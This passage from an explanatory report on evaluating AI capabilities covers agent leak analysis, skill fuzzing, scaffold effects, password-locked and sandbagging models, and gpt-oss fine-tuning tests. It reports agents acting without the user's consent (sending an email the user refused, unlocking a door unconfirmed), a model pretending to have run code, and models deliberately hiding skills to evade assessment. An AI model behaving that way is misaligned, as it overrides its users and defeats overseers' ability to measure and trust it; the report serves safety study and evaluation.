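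In an ordinary program, the code fixes which function calls which, but in an agent, the model's output determines which tools are called at run time. ACaM therefore assumes that once a tool's output has reached the model, the model might pass it to any other tool. This adds paths that the model may never take, just as a sound call graph includes calls that never happen.

Santra and colleagues checked the forms by hand for 24 agents, 14 of which contained leaks the researchers had planted. ACaM scored 0.983 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false answers and has a maximum of 1. Static analysis alone scored 0.934, and language models without static analysis scored 0.814, even with the best of 12 set-ups chosen for each agent. The models usually identified the secret and where it escaped, but often missed a step in between.

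On 43 unmodified agents, ACaM found 123 paths to running an attacker's code or exposing credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all of them exist in the code. It also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, which a language model checked. About 94% of these are routes by which untrusted text can reach the model. Almost any agent that reads outside material has this weakness, so the total is a poor guide to how many practical attacks exist. The strongest evidence is ten working exploits, which all succeeded with a small model that had little safety training, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 when the researchers worded their prompts more carefully. Two of them run before the model makes any decision, so training the model to refuse could not stop them.

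ACaM can analyse only Python, and it can't analyse remote services or deliberately disguised code. It marks what it can't resolve as unknown, with at least one risky exception. If a program builds a file's name while running, ACaM can't determine which file will be opened and labels the data internal by default, so it may miss a secret. Static analysis missed the call to `read_tiff` in the photo-sharing program for much the same reason.

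A "yes" from ACaM also shows access rather than skill. If an agent has a tool that runs any code it receives, ACaM reports that the agent can run code, whether or not the model could write a program that breaks into anything. The assessor still needs the tests of ability described earlier.

### Fuzzing the rules that agents follow

Fuzzing means running a program on many varied inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, apply it to agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular job. Many skills contain safety rules in plain English, such as "always confirm with the user before unlocking a door". Li and colleagues' system, SEFZ, turns each rule into a forbidden chain of events:

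```
user's request → ... → door unlocks     (no confirmation in between)
```

A language model writes ordinary requests that might lead to this chain, without trying to trick or attack the agent. SEFZ runs the agent on each request three times in an isolated environment, records what happened as a graph, and searches the graph for the forbidden chain. A run can also earn partial credit, for instance if the door unlocked but only after a confirmation. SEFZ uses these scores to choose which kinds of rewording to try next.

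It found violations in 120 of 402 skills (29.9%). Li and colleagues had picked those 402 from a marketplace of 13,433 because they had explicit safety rules and could do something consequential, so the rate doesn't apply to skills in general. In one smart-home skill, a plain request to unlock the front door worked without confirmation. The script that asked for confirmation treated no reply as consent, and a second command reached the lock without asking. In another skill, the agent asked whether to send an email, the user refused, and the agent sent it anyway.

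Someone who only read the rules would have missed many of these problems. In 46 of the 120 skills, a separate language model had rated every safety rule as well written. Terms such as "confirm" seemed clear but had no definite meaning for an agent working alone.

The 282 skills in which SEFZ found no violation may still be unsafe. SEFZ ran at most 50 rounds per skill and eight turns per conversation, and it tested only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Apart from a few general checks on actions such as deletion, it can't detect violations of unwritten rules. Its positive findings are also uncertain. SEFZ merges the events of the three runs, so a chain in the merged graph may not have occurred in full in any single run. Li and colleagues reported previously unknown security problems in 26 skills, but maintainers or the marketplace had confirmed the problems in only three of them when the paper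 appeared.

ACaM and SEFZ can compensate for each other's limits. ACaM can find a dangerous path that no test has triggered, but it can't measure how likely a model is to take that path. SEFZ shows what an agent does with realistic requests, so it misses any behavior those requests don't trigger. An assessor could combine them by using the paths that ACaM marks "yes" or "unknown" as targets for SEFZ's fuzzing.

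### Two safe agents and one unsafe pair

Checking each tool or agent separately would not have caught the leak through `STATE`. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves more generally that two agents can reach a forbidden outcome together even when neither can reach it alone.

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in an encrypted file. One agent can copy the file (ability A) and another can fetch the key (ability B). The forbidden outcome, F, is a readable copy of the records, and it needs both:

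```
rule:             {A, B} → F

first agent:      {A}      reaches  {A}
second agent:     {B}      reaches  {B}
both together:    {A, B}   reaches  {A, B, F}
```

The marking procedure for call graphs also works here, except that a rule marks its result only when all its inputs are marked, whereas a function needs just one marked caller. Each agent has only one of the rule's two inputs, so both pass a safety check. Together they have both inputs, and F gets marked. This example is enough to prove the theorem, which is only that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one.

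An ordinary graph can't express this rule, because an arrow from one point to another means that the first is enough to reach the second. An arrow from A to F would wrongly show the first agent as dangerous by itself, and an arrow from B to F would do the same for the second. Drawing both arrows would mean "A or B", and drawing neither would make the pair look safe. Engineers can get around this by adding an artificial point for each combination of abilities, but 20 abilities have more than a million combinations. Spera instead uses a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several points and applies only when all of them are marked. ACaM's conditional answers can record the same kind of joint requirement.

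Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. The paper adds evidence on how common joint requirements are. Of 900 recorded runs in which agents used several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. The runs involved everyday tasks, so the figure doesn't show how often such combinations cause harm.

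The paper appears to be wrong about how hard it is to check whether a given unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one ability would make it safe. Spera states that this check is computationally hard (coNP-complete), but it can be done quickly by running the marking procedure on the whole set and then again with each ability removed. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of abilities.

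The larger difficulty for an assessor is knowing the rules. Nobody has a complete list of which abilities combine into a cyberattack, and a model may have an ability only some of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agents can pool what they have. If the first agent can't pass on the file and the second can't pass on the key, the records stay unreadable. The assessor should test that separation rather than assume it, because the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident cooperated even though they were supposed to be isolated.

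### How much better scaffolds would expose

Researchers disagree about how much hidden ability better scaffolds would bring out. Those who expect large gains argue that companies replace each model within months, before many people have learned to use it well. They also point to specialised products that beat general scaffolds by wide margins. Sceptics answer that companies already train their models to work as agents, and that minimal scaffolds often do about as well as elaborate ones. They add that the next model tends to bring a larger gain than any amount of scaffold work on the old one.

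Switching scaffolds raised one model's score and lowered another's on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a note by the benchmark's team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold. The team suspected that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions written for weaker models were holding back a stronger one.

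*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the next model, Opus 4.6, solved every task in a corrected version of the benchmark using the old scaffold, compared with 92.3% in Claude Code. On the same version, though, GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, than in the old one. An assessor therefore can't assume that a scaffold's advantage will disappear with a newer model.

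The best evidence for small gaps comes from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two products with METR's own simpler scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, which is no better than chance, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Both products may have been at a disadvantage, because they are designed for use with a person who checks in on the work and METR tested them without one.

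*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so even a perfect scaffold could have raised their scores by less than 5 points.

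The same ceiling may partly explain why stronger models seem to depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores from an older programming benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those of Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The Opus models may need less help, but they also had less room to improve. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to their scaffolds, but found that on harder tasks Opus 4.7 gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did.

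The choice of scaffold still makes a large difference on the vulnerability tasks in *SWE-Test*, where no model is near the maximum score. With the checking tool available, GLM-5.2 solved 41.7% of them in Claude Code and 10.0% in Terminus 2, a general scaffold. Kimi-K2.6 solved 35.0% in Claude Code, 16.7% in its own maker's scaffold and 3.7% in Terminus 2. An assessor who assumed that a model performs best in its developer's own scaffold would have missed about half of the tasks Kimi-K2.6 could solve. *AgencyBench* (2026) found the more expected pattern for Opus 4.5, which scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's toolkit than in a general one, but that comparison covered only ten scenarios.

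Small samples make some reported score differences hard to trust. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by up to 0.267, or four tasks. The noise from running each task only once was about 0.133, or two tasks.

Much of the disagreement about scaffolds arises because people compare different things. METR found that a good simple scaffold often matches a good elaborate one. But a scaffold that suits a model badly can hide most of its ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites one leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a software-engineering scaffold and 34% in a general one. Assessors can't know in advance which scaffolds suit a new model, so it makes sense to try several, including a bare loop with a command line and the strongest products available,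 and to base the verdict on the best result. For hacking, where tasks are long and agents can check their own work, failure in a single scaffold is very weak evidence that an attacker would fail too.

Scaffolds with similar success rates can differ greatly in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that, for the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, while the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. At that ratio, a task that costs $20 in the most economical scaffold would cost $800 in the most wasteful one, and an actor with $500 could afford only the first.

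## Testing with fine-tuning

Prompts and scaffolds leave a model's weights unchanged, so they bring out a skill only if somebody finds the right words or tools. In a fine-tuning test, the assessor trains the model on the task, then measures its performance on new problems of the same kind. In experiments on models with deliberately hidden skills, a single worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. OpenAI relied partly on fine-tuning tests when it decided to release gpt-oss in 2025, but those tests assumed a particular attacker with the tools available that year.

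### Why training is a stronger test than asking

*When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) defines a capability evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a task if it were trying to. Prompting can't guarantee that the model is trying, because a model that recognises a test could underperform without consequence. In training, wrong answers lead to weight changes that make right answers more likely. A small change may be enough if the model already encodes what it needs. Training should also correct causes of a low score other than deliberate underperformance, such as refusals, an unfamiliar answer format or the misplaced cut-off that made Qwen3-0.6B answer "yes" to every question.

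In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well. The assessor can split a set of solved problems at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't produce one.

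Supervised fine-tuning depends on the quality of the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score and at least an occasional success to reward. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, 32,000 attempts have about a 3% chance of including a success, and without one the training has nothing to reinforce. Both methods also assume that the model doesn't hold back during training. Hubinger considers holding back a smaller risk with demonstrations than with scored attempts.

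If fine-tuning brings out a skill, anyone with the weights can reach it with about the same amount of training, and so can a fine-tuning customer whose examples the company accepts. Chat users can't train the model, so for them the result is only a reason to search harder for a prompt that brings out the skill. If a thorough attempt at fine-tuning fails, that is evidence that chat users can't reach the skill either, since they can do less. Heavy training can also teach the model a new skill, so a high score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had it.

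### Password-locked models

Researchers can validate an elicitation method only on a model whose hidden skill they already know about, and natural examples are rare. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained open models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without the password. They knew how much skill there was to recover because they could enter the password and measure it.

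The researchers hid four skills behind passwords: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. For the tasks with long answers, training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a page of code. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on one subject could unlock subjects that had a different password.

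When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their full ability, no matter how many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so the tests may have understated what Claude 3 could do. The same problem arises whenever a model is better at a task than the people or models that supply its examples.

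Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining errors, but did worse on mathematics. Without the password, the locked mathematics model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the problems, so it gave too few right answers for training to reward. When the researchers locked a model to output random tokens, reinforcement learning could not unlock it. Training first on some demonstrations of middling quality often helped. An assessor should therefore be wary of a negative result from reinforcement learning alone when a model shows no sign of the dangerous skill.

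A password lock is a simple switch, so skills hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out. The researchers had also trained their models specifically in the hidden skills, which may have made those skills easier to recover. To test a more deeply embedded lock, they trained tiny models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the total was still small.

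*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared methods for drawing out models' hidden skills. Fine-tuning worked best. Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, worked moderately well. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, worked poorly. An assessor who can't train a model should therefore at least try few-shot prompting, and should treat a failure to find a skill through steering as only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

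### An auditing game with five models

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models had a hidden skill, but an assessor doesn't. AISI and its partners therefore set up a blind contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises. Oak's trigger was the number of spaces used to indent its tool description.

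The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tasks.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and declared only Cedar, one of the other two, fit to deploy. One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with added layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original for comparison but still suspected Yew, partly because it expected a more capable model.

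In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on one demonstration of a task raised its score on that task above the level it reached with its password, and the team correctly identified Cedar. The team also became less suspicious of Maple. But the team's total rose only to two out of five, because it wrongly became less suspicious of Oak, which it had classified correctly before. The team had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

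| Method | Cedar | Oak | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading answers | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Many false alarms |
| Trying prompts | Little improvement | 8-point rise on hacking | Some rises as large or larger |
| Deception probes | Clear signal on many tasks | No useful signal | False alarms |
| Training on one example of the same task | Full performance | 35-point rise on hacking, found after the game | Some rises of about 10 points, and far more at tic-tac-toe |
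| Training on a different task | Large rises on most tasks | Almost no rise | Some rises |
| Training not to refuse | No rise | No rise | No rise |

The probes were right about Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. Its doubts were reasonable, because Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes.

Training was the best of the methods, but harmless models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The extreme case was tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in its one demonstration. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its trigger, so most of the improvement from training had some other cause.

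An assessor who wants to know whether a skill is reachable can avoid part of this difficulty by relying on the score after training. It then doesn't matter whether the earlier score was low because of sandbagging or because nobody had found a good prompt. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the evaluated task to remove any sandbagging, which they found easier than detecting it.

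The results of fine-tuning depend heavily on the training task. Training on other tasks raised Cedar's scores widely but did almost nothing for Oak on hacking. A developer who trained only on harmless tasks, to avoid handling dangerous demonstrations, could therefore miss a skill hidden as narrowly as Oak's. Training the models not to refuse also failed to unlock hidden skills, although it had worked for Hofstätter and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues suggest the results differed because earlier researchers used training examples much closer to the test tasks.

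These results come from very few models, and both underperforming models in the final game came from the same original. The tasks also had clear right answers, whereas an open-ended research task might have no reliable demonstrations to train on.

### Training only part of a model

Full fine-tuning can teach a model many new behaviours, so the result may reveal little about what was there before. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, deal with this by restricting how much the training can change. They show the model examples of a behaviour but let training adjust only a random fraction of the numbers it would normally adjust, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more fully under this restriction than a model that has to learn it. They measure the difference with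 a ratio:

```
recovered share = score after restricted training / score after full training
```

One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes pretends to have run code. The test's own prompts did not trigger this behaviour, although other researchers had found prompts that did through a large automated search. When training could adjust 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for pretending to run code. It was 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found in the model.

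The method also worked on models with deliberately hidden behaviours, such as flattery and leaving out warnings. Kane and colleagues made five of these models, each with a matching control. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from their controls, but restricted training distinguished all five. It also distinguished seven models made by another team from their shared original, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. The models learned nothing when training could adjust too few parameters, and the difference between them disappeared when it could adjust all of them.

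All of these tests measured behaviour rather than capability. Almost any modern model can write an angry message, so the experiments measured how readily a model would start to do so. A dangerous skill may depend on knowledge that a model doesn't have, and the method may not distinguish models that have such a skill from models that don't. The method also needs examples of the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it gives false positives or false negatives. A positive result doesn't show which prompt triggers the behaviour, so it doesn't settle whether a chat user could reach it.

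### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether fine-tuning could bring the model to the "High" threshold in its safety framework, in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

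Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing, which left its general ability intact, and then trained it to perform as well as possible in each of the two domains. They did not do this for AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from High in that area. They compared the model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

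The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It remained well below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four more tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test. Training raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

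Wallace and colleagues estimated that 367 tries per challenge would raise the model's success rate on the professional challenges to 75%. A well-funded attacker might be able to make that many tries when searching open-source code in private, but doing so on a live system would be risky because defenders could notice.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain. On most of the biology tests, at least one open model already scored at or near its level. OpenAI released the weights in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision.

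The comparison with other open models was cautious because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models. They therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. The comparison with the High threshold is harder for outsiders to check. The training took so many resources that OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work.

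METR (2025), one of those assessors, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented, including one to report how many failures came from refusal and how many from lack of ability. It considers the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the High threshold, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Readers can compare gpt-oss with o3, but they can't tell how close either model was to the threshold.

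### Stronger attackers, later tools and newer models

METR notes that its review did not cover actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI assumed. For instance, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which someone else could then build on.

The test may also have underestimated what the assumed attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that none of their hacking exercises involved previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they used simple scaffolds. Anyone with the weights can now combine them with better scaffolds. The checking tool in *SWE-Test*, which appeared only in 2026, nearly doubled other models' average success at one step towards finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI's results don't show how much such a tool would help gpt-oss.

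The models OpenAI used for comparison are also out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A score below o3's is therefore much weaker evidence of how a model compares with the best closed models than it was in 2025.

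Open models have advanced too. At its release, gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a standard programming test. By 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were solving nearly all of SWE-Bench Pro V2. These are different benchmarks, so the scores don't show how large the gain was, and hacking requires more than programming skill. But the newer models still need their own tests, because the result for gpt-oss offers no assurance about them.

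Comparing each new model with existing open models can also mislead developers over a series of releases. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable even as open models approach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as how much danger it adds.

### Positive controls

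When fine-tuning fails to bring out a skill, either the skill is missing or the fine-tuning is too weak to find it. To distinguish the two, the assessor needs a positive control, which is a model they know has the skill hidden in it. The failure is evidence that the skill is missing only if the same fine-tuning method brings out the hidden skill in the control.

How much the failure counts depends on the method's sensitivity *s*, the chance that it finds a skill that is there. Let π be the probability the assessor gave to the skill before the search. If the method never reports a skill that is absent, then:

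```
P(skill is there, given a failed search) = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)
```

If the assessor starts with a probability of 30%, a failed search with a sensitivity of 90% lowers it to about 4%. A failed search with a sensitivity of 20% lowers it only to about 26%.

A few controls can't establish a high sensitivity. If a method succeeds on all *n* controls, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/*n*). Training on one demonstration of the same task worked on both Cedar and Oak, which gives a lower bound of only 22%. Establishing a sensitivity of at least 90% would take 29 successes out of 29. The calculation also assumes that the controls resemble the hidden skills the assessor is worried about.

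The controls also need to be reasonably difficult. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that success on an easy control is weak evidence that a method will work on harder cases. It also argues that little can be learned about a method from its failure on a model that has lost the skill. The assessor can guard against lost skill by checking that the control still performs well with its password. The control should also match the real case in task, model size and training budget. Training on unrelated tasks worked on Cedar but failed on Oak, so an assessor who had validated it only on Cedar would have wrongly trusted it on Oak.

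In the gpt-oss test, the released model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, and after training it scored above the human expert baseline. This is close to a positive control, because it shows that the training could uncover ability that refusals had hidden. On hacking tasks, gpt-oss never refused, and training barely changed its scores. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its failures to general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor use of time and tools, which the model's original training had already worked on extensively. Their explanation is plausible, but the scores would also have stayed flat if the model had a hacking skill that their method couldn't reach. Running the same training on a similar model with a known, hidden hacking skill would help distinguish these explanations.

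## Telling whether training drew out a capability or taught it

A model that does well after fine-tuning may have learned the skill from the fine-tuning itself, as with tic-tac-toe in the auditing game. This objection applies to every fine-tuning test, because enough training can teach a model almost anything. Researchers have tried to answer it by measuring how much information the training had to supply. On arithmetic and similar tasks, drawing out a skill took far less information than teaching one, but researchers have hardly tried the method on dangerous skills.

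### The cost to an attacker

The working definition of reachability doesn't depend on where a skill comes from, but the origin affects how hard the skill is to reach. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that people with few resources might be able to draw out a latent capability, because doing so may take very little data and computing. Teaching a new capability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. Before training, a model with a latent capability can look identical to one without it, because both fail the test.

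Suppose an expert charges $50 to write one training example. If four examples draw out the skill, they cost $200, which the actor with $500 can afford. If the model needs a thousand examples to learn the skill, they cost $50,000, which is too much for this actor but not for the well-funded attacker OpenAI had in mind when it tested gpt-oss. That attacker can reach the skill either way, so whether training draws it out or teaches it hardly affects the verdict.

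Whether training drew out a skill or taught it can affect what the developer should do. If the model already has the skill, a chat user might find a prompt that brings it out without any training. If nearly all of the skill comes from the training examples, an attacker could probably use them to teach another open model of similar quality. The developer would then achieve less by withholding this model's weights and more by restricting access to the examples.

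### Rare answers and new ones

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. In their account, training draws out a capability when it makes behaviours in that set more likely, and creates one when it adds behaviours to the set.

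A big jump in a test score is compatible with either. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of a right answer against a wrong one change like this:

```
new odds = old odds × exp(extra reward for the right answer / β)
```

Suppose a model gives one right answer for every 1,000 wrong ones, the right answer earns 1 extra point of reward, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000, so right answers become 22 times as common as wrong ones. The score rises from 0.1% to about 96%, although the model could already produce the right answer before training. An assessor could have discovered that ability by taking a few thousand samples from the original model.

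That check is less useful for tasks that require a long series of unlikely steps, because ordinary sampling may never get through all of them even if the model can do each one. Li and Liu argue that search, tools or rewards for useful intermediate steps can bring new behaviours within the model's reach. Breaking into a network is probably such a task, so a lack of successful samples would not show that training taught the skill. Li and Liu give no standard way to measure accessible support.

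### Counting the trained parameters

Researchers can also restrict training, as Kane and colleagues did, but to far fewer parameters. A few parameters can hold only a little information, so if changing them is enough to produce the skill, most of it must have been in the model already.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports how far training a small number of parameters can close the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the pretrained model scores 20% and the fine-tuned one 80%, a score of 50% closes half the gap. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of it, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. At 16 bits each, 10,000 parameters take up 20 kilobytes. The pattern held across several model families and sizes, including reasoning models. A better choice of parameters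 might work with fewer, so these counts are upper bounds.

The number of parameters needed depends heavily on the training method. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a small add-on recovered 73–90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters, which would be 3 million in a model with 10 billion. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on grade-school maths problems by training 13 parameters. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached only 83% and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a model trained on demonstrations also has to absorb many details that have nothing to do with getting the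 answer right, whereas a reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded.

Although only 13 parameters were trained, they adjust weights throughout the model, because the method combines them with fixed random matrices and the model's existing weights. In another experiment in the same paper, with a different set-up, the model scored 88.2% on the grade-school problems before this training and 91.8% after it. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from adjusting to the test conditions. On one set of harder competition problems, though, the score rose from 30.0% to 54.5%. Morris and colleagues note that the original training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

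In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) look for the shortest program that makes a model reach a given score, which lets them compare different methods. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or weight changes, all compressed, and its length includes everything except standard software libraries. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on the grade-school problems. Without such a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

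Their best answer to the objection that fine-tuning taught the skill comes from a blank model, whose weights are still random. The same adaptation methods brought the pretrained Olmo3-7B to 67.6% but a blank copy to only 1.1%. The fine-tuning data could not have taught the skill by itself, so the pretrained model must have contributed most of it. An assessor could run a similar comparison for a dangerous skill. However, a blank model can't read the question, so its failure doesn't show that the pretrained model had the particular skill. A better comparison would be a model that has general language ability but no training on the subject.

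The program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report don't count the data and computing used in the search, so a short program may still take a lot of both to find. The first attacker would have to run that search, but could then easily share the resulting half-kilobyte file. The measured lengths are also upper bounds on the shortest possible length, since no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case.

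A developer's later training can greatly shorten the program needed to reach a skill. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to get its best score on the maths problems. After the later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little further. This may be partly because that training included the same kind of problems.

### Excess description length

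The number of training examples is a poor measure of how much a model learned, because some examples contain far more information than others. A model that guesses evenly among four options can learn at most 2 bits from being told the answer, while a page of code can contain thousands of bits. This would help explain why the password-locked models needed many more demonstrations for multiple-choice questions than for code.

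Donoway and colleagues therefore count bits. A model's loss on an example measures how much the correct answer surprises it. If the model gave that answer a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gave 1/16, the loss is 4 bits. The researcher records the loss on each example just before the model first learns from it. When training is finished, which may take several passes through the data, the researcher measures the average loss on new examples. Excess description length (EDL) is:

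```
EDL = (loss 1 + loss 2 + … + loss n) − n × final test loss
```

To see why this measures learning, imagine Alice wants to send Bob the answers to all the training examples. Both have the same model, and both train it on each answer before Alice sends the next. As the model improves, it predicts the answers better, so Alice can send them in fewer bits. The sum of the losses is the total number of bits she has to send. Some of each answer stays unpredictable even after training, and the formula subtracts that part. The remainder is the information the model took from the examples and can use on new ones.

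Here are two invented cases with the same final test loss of 0.5 bits:

```
4 examples:      4 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 4 × 0.5  =      4 bits
1,000 examples:  1,000 × 2.5 − 1,000 × 0.5    =  2,000 bits
```

The first model had a high loss on one answer and then learned almost nothing more, which suggests that it already had the skill. The second absorbed 500 times as much information to reach the same test loss, as one would expect if it had to learn the skill from scratch. The larger number of examples alone doesn't explain the gap, because the first model's EDL would still be 4 bits if it trained on another 996 examples with a loss of 0.5 bits each.

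Memorising the training answers does not raise the EDL. If the answers are coin flips, the model's loss is about 1 bit per example before training and still 1 bit on new examples afterwards, so the EDL is about zero.

### Toy models of learning

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to work out what the measure should look like when training draws out a skill and when it teaches one.

Suppose a model knows eight rules for responding to a question, and each rule gives a different answer. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", all of which are correct in some sense. One example with the right answer is enough to identify which rule applies, and after training on it the model answers every question correctly. The model had given that answer a probability of 1/8, so its loss on the example was 3 bits. Those 3 bits only selected an ability that the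 model already had.

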